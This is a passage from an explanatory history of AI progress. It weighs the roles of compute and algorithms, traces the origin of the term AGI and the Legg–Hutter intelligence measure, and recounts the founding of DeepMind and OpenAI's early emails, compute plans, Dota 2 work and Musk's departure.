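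By this measure, better methods contributed about as much to progress in image classification as computing power did. Most of these methods reduced the computing power needed, and fewer reduced the amount of data needed.

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied progress in language models using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach the same loss halved about every eight months, but growth in compute still contributed more than better methods did. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If compute doubles every six months and better methods halve the compute required every eight, then over two years compute grows 16-fold and methods make that compute 8 times as effective. That is four doublings from compute and three from methods, or 57% and 43% of the total.

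The percentages are less precise than they look. The 95% range for the halving time was 4 to 25 months in vision and about 5 to 14 in language. The effects of compute and methods are hard to separate, mainly because both improved almost every year, so few systems combine new methods with little compute or old methods with a lot. Researchers also choose methods that suit the compute they have, and well-funded companies attract good researchers, so a company with more compute may also have better methods.

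The share of data is even harder to determine. Training compute for a language model is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a company that doubles the amount of text for the same model also doubles the compute. Better choice of text, which raised scores so much in the DataComp-LM experiments, needs no extra training compute, so a study of this kind can easily attribute the resulting gains to better methods.

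Shapley values do not remove the dependence between causes either. In the example above, 10 of the 25 points appeared only when compute and methods improved together, and the calculation assigns half of these to each. This convention is reasonable, but someone who wants to know what would have happened without GPUs needs the first two numbers rather than the averages.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

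Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to test Ho's estimate that better methods had made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations of that period from small models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. Together, these innovations explained a factor of less than 10. Other innovations, which the group looked up in the literature, contributed another factor of less than 10, so the total was below 100, far short of 22,000.

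The group found most of the missing factor when it trained models at several sizes. As compute grew, the loss fell faster for transformers than for LSTMs, an older type of language network. Their scaling laws therefore have different exponents, and the two lines move apart on a logarithmic chart.

Suppose a transformer needs half as much compute as an LSTM to reach the same loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it then needs only 1/128 as much. These numbers are made up, but they show why tests on small models understate the transformer's advantage at larger scales. When Gundlach's group accounted for scale, they could explain an improvement of about 6,900-fold, mostly due to the change from LSTMs to transformers.

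Such differences in exponent are unusual. Most other innovations that Gundlach's group tested helped by about the same factor at every size. The Baidu researchers had found the same for better designs in 2017.

This makes a single figure for algorithmic progress misleading. Someone who trained a small language model in 2023 gained far less from a decade of research than a company that trained a huge one. The transformer would have been a modest improvement if compute had stayed at its 2012 level, and the extra compute would have improved models much less if researchers had kept using LSTMs. Part of the progress that Ho's method attributes to algorithms therefore happened only because companies paid for more compute. However, Gundlach's group extrapolated its lines to models far larger than any it trained, and the result depends heavily on the exponents.

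### The bitter lesson

The reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. In his examples of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but methods based on search and learning overtook those programs as computation became cheaper. The lesson is bitter because researchers had put so much work into knowledge that did not matter in the end.

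The opposing view is that new ideas produced the progress. OpenAI's own estimates are some of the best evidence for this, because many of the most important ideas needed very little compute. The first experiments with attention in translation took about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about three times as much as AlexNet. Adam, which became a standard rule for adjusting weights, took less than an eighth as much as AlexNet. Google's 2016 translation system was trained on 96 GPUs for nine days, or about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP under OpenAI's assumptions. A year later, the transformer translated better with less than a twentieth of that training compute.

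Differences in compute also don't explain some landmark results. Epoch AI estimates that Google's cat network used 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, slightly more than AlexNet, yet AlexNet was far better at naming objects. The Lugano group's traffic-sign networks used about 1/500 as much compute as AlexNet.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes as the "reductive answer" the view that neural networks won because the relevant computation became trillions of times cheaper and the internet made data cheap. It adds that this view leaves out research altogether, including dozens of small improvements to training and the correction of old errors, such as the belief that large networks were bound to overfit.

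Leech's group also cites a calculation of how much new knowledge a good image classifier requires. Given what researchers knew in 2011, someone could describe a network with 95% accuracy on ImageNet, including all its settings, in 1,032 bits, or 129 bytes, which is enough to store 129 letters of plain English text. Researchers still needed years and many failed experiments to find this network, so its short description does not by itself show that computing power, rather than new ideas, explains the revolution.

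Sutton's claim was about which methods last, not whether methods matter, and the evidence supports it. The transformer contains hardly any knowledge of grammar, and in Gundlach's experiments its advantage grew with compute. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and beat the version that had learned from them. Watson, with its 100 or so specialized techniques, did not lead to today's language models. However, these examples are a biased sample, because two are famous successes and one is a famous dead end. Sutton's essay has the same weakness.

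Using the most compute does not guarantee having the best model. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often far less. These included models that had advanced the state of the art, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The forum user backslashN adds in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

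Anthropic therefore got more out of each unit of compute, though its figure leaves out experiments and any larger models that helped to train the released ones. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better network designs and how much from better data or reinforcement learning. Studies like Ho's cannot answer this, because they measure how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss after the first stage of training does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

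### AI's own help with research

Dividing the credit for progress between compute and ideas assumes that people come up with the ideas. AI models now do a growing share of the research, and they run on the same kinds of chips used for training. If a company buys more chips and uses them to run thousands of AI agents that find a better training method, the studies described above would count the result as algorithmic progress, even though it came from using more compute.

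This use of compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling about every month in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute among uses.

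It is hard to tell from public statistics how much AI's help speeds up progress, because spending on compute is rising at the same time. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access to its internal data so they can monitor measures like these.

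## AGI before the large laboratories, and the founding of DeepMind

The founders of AI wanted machines with general intelligence from the start. John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The roboticist Rodney Brooks dates the proposal to 31 August 1955. McCarthy and his co-authors conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In 1958 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that in "a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) quotes both passages. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, according to Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence*.

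According to Roitblat, most researchers had turned to specific problems by the end of the 1960s, and later to those with economic value. Chess shows how this work moved away from the original aim of general intelligence. As late as 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that winning at chess would require general intelligence. Programmers instead reduced the game to a search through a tree of moves and countermoves, and the winning programs could do nothing but play chess.

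Some of the field's leading figures complained that so few of their colleagues pursued general intelligence. Nils Nilsson, who had helped to build one of the first mobile robots that could plan their own actions, urged colleagues in 1995 to keep their "eye on the prize". In 2005 he proposed measuring progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could do. Marvin Minsky, a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, told an audience in Boston in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". McCarthy wrote in 2007 that many researchers had redefined AI in ways that left people to do part of the work.

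### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution* recounts that Gubrud was writing about the dangers of new weapons, and few people noticed the phrase.

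The AI researcher Ben Goertzel spread the term without knowing of Gubrud's paper. In about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people who worked on narrower systems. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel explains in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) that they didn't use "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak and already had another meaning in philosophy. Goertzel also liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer from IQ tests. He admitted that "general" was a problem, since no real system can be equally good at everything.

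This is a recollection from nine years later, and its dates are unreliable. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but it came out in 2007. He also says he first met Gubrud at a conference in 2010, whereas in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) he says they first met at AGI-09, the 2009 conference. The main story is the same in both accounts.

An annual AGI conference began in 2008, and at the second one Seth Baum, Goertzel and a colleague surveyed the experts present (Baum, *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*). The community was small, and Goertzel (2007) wrote that there had been "distressingly little research" on systems that could reflect on themselves and learn creatively, although mainstream AI conferences had begun to hold workshops on human-level intelligence. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that in the 1990s people thought anyone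 who talked of building thinking machines was "a nutcase".

A remark from the time supports Goertzel, though pioneers have reason to exaggerate how lonely they were. In a comment under his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg told a reader that most AGI researchers he knew did not mention AGI in their papers, "for fear of being labelled a crank". A count of papers using the term would therefore underestimate how many researchers had AGI as their goal.

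### A formula for intelligence

If AGI was to be a scientific goal, its supporters needed to say what they were trying to build. Legg had worked on this for his doctorate with Marcus Hutter in Lugano, at the institute where Cireşan's group later trained its image networks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and others and distilled them into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula:

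Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be any system that receives information and acts.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe, including random behaviour, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
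- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum, which halves with every extra bit.

Suppose the environment is a game in which two fair coins are tossed each round and the agent has to guess the number of heads. A correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the total cannot exceed 1. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time and can expect a total of 0.5, while an agent that picks zero, one or two at random is right a third of the time and can expect about 0.33. The formula multiplies an agent's expected total in each game by that game's weight, then adds up the results for all games.

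The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Their example is an IQ question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The more complicated formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but the test counts only 10 as correct. Agents that prefer simple explanations should therefore do well on average.

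A specialist scores badly by this measure. If the shortest program for the coin game had 20 bits and the one for chess had 500, the coin game would count 2⁴⁸⁰ times as much as chess, a factor with 145 digits. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would gain almost nothing from its skill at chess and would fail at nearly everything else. But the same weighting gives almost no weight to nearly everything people care about, since a hospital or a law court takes far more bits to describe than a coin game.

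Nobody can compute the score exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program for each environment. A search can keep finding shorter programs, but it can't in general prove that one is the shortest, because that requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that do. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore tested agents on a random sample of short programs. Legg gave DeepMind as his address on that paper.

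The choice of weights is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights. A program's length, and so its weight, also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter considered this a minor problem, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits. But 100 extra bits change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, and in 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that an awkward choice of language can make almost any agent look brilliant or stupid.

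The measure influenced what Legg thought worth building, though it was never a practical test. It defines intelligence by rewards, as reinforcement learning does, and requires one agent to cope with many environments. DeepMind's Atari system applied the same idea on a small scale, using one design for 49 games.

### Forecasts based on computing power

Long before AlexNet, growth in computing power had persuaded some people that AGI was within reach. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and he expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and predicted human-level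 AI by 2029. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold difference between estimates shifts the forecast by only about ten years.

Legg made the same kind of argument in his post, with newer figures. He plotted the fastest supercomputers of the past 50 years and predicted about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The first prediction was quite accurate, as the fastest machine reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020 and passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. Legg noted that a desktop computer with two good graphics cards could perform about 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He mentioned a recent paper, very probably by Raina's group, in which such cards trained deep networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors.

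He concluded that "computer power is unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help people search for algorithms and make inefficient ones usable. His conclusion depends heavily on the growth he predicted. The fastest supercomputer of late 2009 would have needed about 17,000 years for the training run that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra, while a machine performing 10²⁰ operations per second would need less than four months.

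Legg looked to neuroscience for algorithms. Experiments showed that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning, which he took as a strong hint that the method was relevant to AGI, although many people had told him it was not. The cortex was harder to understand, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning, including deep networks, would produce something able to fill its role.

Legg thought 2025 the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, gave 2028 as his average, and was 90% confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, who wrote about AI risk, objected in the comments that such a narrow range needed a good explanation, since other experts disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had similar estimates, but conceded that this was "quite likely a selection bias". He left the forecast unchanged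 in December 2011. More recently he has given a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do.

### The founding of DeepMind

In 2009 Legg was a researcher at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis from his school days. The fullest early account is Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019). Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but Hassabis declined to be interviewed.

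In August 2010, before DeepMind was founded, Hassabis gave a talk near San Francisco entitled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", with the company's logo on the first slide. He argued that researchers who wrote down rules for thinking had underestimated how subtle the brain is, and that those who tried to copy its wiring were working at the wrong level, as if they were studying a computer's transistors to understand a spreadsheet. He wanted to copy the brain's general methods instead, such as replaying experiences during sleep and learning from them. DeepMind's Atari program later did something similar when it trained on random samples of its past moves.

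According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the conference because he wanted to meet Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. Thiel had said at the 2009 conference that his greatest fear about superintelligent machines was that they would take too long to arrive. He supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind first raised. Elon Musk invested later, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who considered advanced AI dangerous. Tallinn says his fund joined in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

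Hodson writes that DeepMind's mission had always been to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. The company was more guarded in public. At the beginning of 2014, its single-page website promised "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms". *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), a report by the news agency AFP, quotes part of the page.

Concern about safety also dates from before the company's success. On Halloween 2009 Legg gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to 50 people in London. His last slide described a scenario for the early 2020s, and Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, thought it deserved the most attention. In a written interview in 2011, Legg called advanced AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered disease. These statements are better evidence of his beliefs than anything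 the founders have said since becoming famous, because he had little to gain from them and risked some harm to his reputation.

### The auction of Hinton's group

AlexNet's victory in September 2012 made a few researchers very valuable. The Chinese company Baidu offered Hinton $12 million, and he wondered whether he could get more. He set up a company, DNNresearch, on a lawyer's advice with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. It had no products or other staff. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) recounts how Hinton auctioned it by email that December from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, which was two years old and soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and sold to Google. He could probably have got a higher price, but he cared more about where the three of them would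 work.

That is nearly $15 million a person, but the price does not show that Google wanted AGI. The University of Toronto's announcement of the sale, *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), lists speech recognition, computer vision and language understanding as the areas that would benefit. DeepMind was the only bidder whose founders had set out to build AGI.

### Google buys DeepMind

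Google confirmed in January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind but did not disclose the price. AFP cited reports of $400 million to $500 million. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported more than $500 million, and Hodson later gave $600 million. According to Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, the technology site Re/code reported that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had led the deal himself and that it was largely a way to hire talent.

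Accounts conflict on why the founders sold DeepMind. Hodson writes that the company had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. According to a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, describes growing difficulty in raising money. Thiel had invested partly because AGI was an unfashionable bet, and by late 2012 he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising. Both versions could be true, since a company may have enough money for the present but not for the computers and staff it will need later. But both came out years after the sale, when the founders' independence from Google had become a sensitive subject.

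Two people familiar with the deal told Efrati at the time that Google had also agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of DeepMind's technology. Five years later, one of Hodson's sources described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put any AGI that DeepMind might build under the board's control. Another source told him that all three founders were members of the board. If the description of the contract is right, Google signed an agreement about AGI two years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. But the contract is not public, and outsiders could not check whether the board did anything. Three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that DeepMind still refused to say who was on the board or whether it had ever officially met.

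## OpenAI's letters, charter and contracts

On 25 May 2015, sixteen months after Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the startup funding company he ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he wrote that the mission would be to create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, answered "Agree on all". They announced OpenAI that December.

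Outsiders can read these emails because Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails released that year and gives the source of each. Each side had reason to publish what helped its case. The founding emails come from court documents, and Altman's promise of a nonprofit supports Musk's complaint that OpenAI betrayed a charity. The main letters about computing power come from OpenAI's blog, where the company used them to show that it needed billions of dollars. Several letters are partly redacted. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses Musk of cherry-picking from the private journal of co-founder Greg Brockman, but OpenAI also chose which emails to put on its blog.

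The emails are still better evidence of the founders' aims than their later speeches, because the founders wrote the emails at the time and to one another. Selective release can hide doubts and disagreements, but an email from 2015 does contain the phrase "the first general AI". A more awkward problem is that many of the emails went to Musk, the largest early donor, and in some of them the founders asked for money.

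### The public goal and the private one

OpenAI's launch statement, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), says the organization's goal is to "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity. It does not use the term AGI. Brockman and the research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in it that AI might eventually match people at virtually every intellectual task, and that the world would then need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. They hoped OpenAI would become that institution but did not promise to build human-level AI, though Altman had privately proposed doing so.

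None of the released emails explains the difference, but recruitment is a likely reason. Brockman wanted wording that would appeal to researchers, many of whom still thought talk of AGI was eccentric, and Musk wrote three days before the launch that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. The founders also seldom used the term themselves. It first appears in the archive in June 2017, and before that they wrote "AI", "general AI" or "human level AI".

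The founders also chose the announced budget partly for effect. They had been thinking of $100 million, but Musk wanted to say $1 billion so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. He offered to cover whatever others did not. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) cites OpenAI's account that Musk gave under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million in total.

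OpenAI's public promise of openness also had private limits. The launch statement encouraged researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was right for the time being, for recruitment purposes. Musk answered "Yup". The launch statement itself has changed since 2015. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quote the founders as wanting AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website now says just "as possible".

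Fear of Google recurs in the early emails. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer, and he proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of creating a true machine mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and he said it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Fear of DeepMind's effort to build AGI therefore helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, which had the same goal.

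### Sutskever's change of mind about computing power

In the same month, Musk complained that researchers were taking surprisingly long to work out how a machine could form concepts, which did not sound hard to him. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He said computers might also be too slow, but there was no way to tell. In his view, powerful ideas came from top people, and large clusters of computers were well worth having but mattered less.

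In September 2016 Microsoft offered to sell OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if OpenAI would promote Microsoft's software. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped that condition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave OpenAI a supercomputer that was in high demand, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

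On 12 June 2017 Sutskever wrote in an update to Musk that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". He was mainly comparing two uses of a cluster, running one big experiment quickly and running many experiments side by side, rather than comparing computing power with ideas. He explained that a large cluster used to be good only for running many small experiments, so a university laboratory with a few machines could compete with Google.

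Two developments since his earlier letter had changed this. The first was in engineering, where many groups had learned to spread one training run over hundreds of GPUs. Each GPU computes the gradient for its share of the examples, the program averages the gradients, and all the GPUs make the same adjustment to the weights. AlexNet had been trained on two GPUs, but Facebook had just trained a large ImageNet network on 256, with an almost proportional gain in speed. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

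The other development was OpenAI's own work on Dota 2, a video game played between two teams of five. The group had begun with a simpler one-against-one version. A single experiment on that version already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and adding more made the program play better. Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times as large.

He set out the wider argument on 12 July 2017, in a letter headed "The business of building AGI". He wrote that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. Breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. Researchers lost track of longer experiments, he argued, and used a bigger model if an experiment was shorter, so the speed of the hardware determined what they could discover.

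Sutskever still thought new ideas were needed, and he listed several that were missing, such as how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another, and how it could cope with unfamiliar situations. But he now thought that researchers with fast enough computers would find the right algorithms, just as physicists with a big enough particle accelerator would work out how the universe works. He concluded that OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million plus running costs. He estimated that Google's Brain group had about 100,000. He also wrote that there was reason to believe AGI could be built with less than $10 billion in hardware, but the published part of the letter contains no calculation to support this.

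Because this letter was a request for capital, its emphasis on capital is unsurprising. But the shift extended beyond Sutskever and OpenAI's staff. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, told Musk that computing power was probably necessary for AGI "and possibly even sufficient". He argued that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. The timing was odd, since Google had published the transformer seven months earlier.

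OpenAI's leaders had decided by the summer of 2017 that they needed vastly more computing power, on the evidence of a video game and a few results from Google and Facebook. Hestness's group at Baidu published its straight-line scaling results at the end of that year, and Kaplan's scaling laws for language models came in 2020. These later results supported the decision with much more evidence than OpenAI's leaders had when they made it.

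### How the predictions turned out

Sutskever attached dates to many of his claims:

| Prediction in June or July 2017 | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Solve one-against-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | OpenAI's program beat the best players on 11 August |
| Solve the problem of adversarial examples, images altered to fool a network | End of August 2017 | Still unsolved years later |
| Get a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate two balls | December 2017 | Altman was still planning the demonstrations in December 2018 |
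| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Not solved |
| AI proves a long-standing theorem and consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | AI systems reached this level in 2025 and 2026 |
| Chips for deep learning become ten times faster every year | 2021 or 2022 | About 1.4 times faster a year in the largest training runs, by Epoch AI's figures |

He also predicted convincing chatbots by July 2020. GPT-3 had appeared two months earlier, so whether he was right depends on what counts as convincing. He was more careful about AGI. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", provided someone had the right algorithm. He expected finding it to take another two to four years, which implies a date between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI announced the "AGI era" in September 2026, with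 GPT-6 Astra.

The hardware forecast was the worst of these. It implied a 10,000-fold gain over four years, at tenfold a year, whereas the actual rate of 1.4 times a year gives about a fourfold gain. Companies instead bought more chips and ran them for longer. If Sutskever meant his $10 billion to cover a company's whole bill, this made AGI research far more expensive than he had expected. By October 2025 OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. However, that sum includes the computing needed to answer customers' questions over many years, and a single record training run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the contract alone does not refute his estimate.

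He was also wrong about the route. His June update called self-play, in which copies of a program compete against one another, "a key path to AGI", because each improvement makes the opponent harder to beat. In January 2018 Brockman still described self-play as OpenAI's credible path. These letters barely mention text prediction. OpenAI's leaders were right to expect large gains from computing power, but language models produced most of those gains.

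### What Dota 2 showed

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the full Dota project. Dota is harder for a program than Go. A match takes about 20,000 decisions, compared with 150 in Go, each decision has at least 8,000 possible actions, and a team sees only the part of the map near its own units.

OpenAI used an existing reinforcement learning method and a network of 159 million parameters, most of them in an LSTM rather than a transformer. The program played against its current version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the rest. It was also rewarded for intermediate successes such as collecting resources, because wins alone would have been too rare a signal. At peak, 1,536 GPUs adjusted the weights, and each adjustment used nearly three million moments of play.

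Training lasted from June 2018 to April 2019 and took about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 140,000 times as much as AlexNet. On 13 April 2019 the program beat OG, the world champions, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although OpenAI counted as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned. The match against OG was simpler than normal Dota because the program could handle only 17 of the game's 117 characters. Programmers had also written fixed rules for some of its decisions, such as the order in which to buy equipment.

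Berner and colleagues concluded that the key ingredient was scale, but their smaller experiments gave more mixed evidence. With eight times as many machines and eight times as much data per adjustment, the program reached a given skill level about 2.5 times as fast, so it needed about 3.2 times as much computation in total. Learning speed could halve if the program trained on each piece of data two or three times instead of once, or if it used games that were a few minutes out of date. The group wrote that high-quality data mattered "even more than compute". These experiments covered only the first week or so of training, and the group suspected that using more data per adjustment would help more later on.

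OpenAI later trained a second program from scratch with the final design and settings. It used a fifth as much computation as the original and won more than 98% of its games against the program that had beaten the champions. Most of the original run had thus gone into finding that design and those settings, with the game and the network changing every couple of weeks. This fits Sutskever's claim that computing power helps people find good methods.

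Shivon Zilis kept Musk informed about OpenAI. In April 2018, long before the match with OG, she told him that the Dota program's rapid improvement was making staff worry that AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought.

### The search for capital and Musk's exit

The day after Sutskever's letter about the business of building AGI, Brockman and Musk met and discussed OpenAI's legal structure. According to Brockman's notes, Musk thought that a nonprofit had been right at first but might not be any more, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman outlined a path from a research nonprofit to a company combining research and hardware from 2018, and then to a "government project" at an unknown date. When the program beat the best one-on-one players in August, Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

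The talks failed over control. OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) describes Musk as demanding majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. The emails partly support this. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI's summary quotes these words but omits the rest of the sentence, in which Musk said this would change quickly. He wanted a board of 12 to 16 people and about a quarter of the influence. The full email appears further down the same page.

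On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They added that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that Musk himself feared Demis Hassabis might create one. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their own decisions. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, and that discussions were over.

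The letter is good evidence that the founders took AGI seriously, because they risked losing their largest donor over who would control it. People do not usually take that risk over a technology they consider a marketing phrase. But the letter shows just as clearly that money and power were part of the discussion as soon as the founders began considering a company.

For a while it seemed the nonprofit might continue. Brockman and Sutskever thought donors would give hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. In early 2018 they considered selling digital tokens to the public, but members of OpenAI's safety team objected and Musk refused to support the idea. Brockman reported that people they had convinced that AGI would arrive within ten years had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments.

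Musk saw two options, a major expansion of either OpenAI or Tesla's AI work. Karpathy favoured attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow". He estimated that DeepMind might already be spending half a billion dollars a year, which Google's parent company could easily afford, and thought only revenue from self-driving cars could pay for research on that scale within a decade. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI publicly attributed his departure to a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work, as Fortune (2019) reported. The emails suggest the dispute over money and control was at least as important. That December he told his former colleagues to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

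### The charter's definition of AGI

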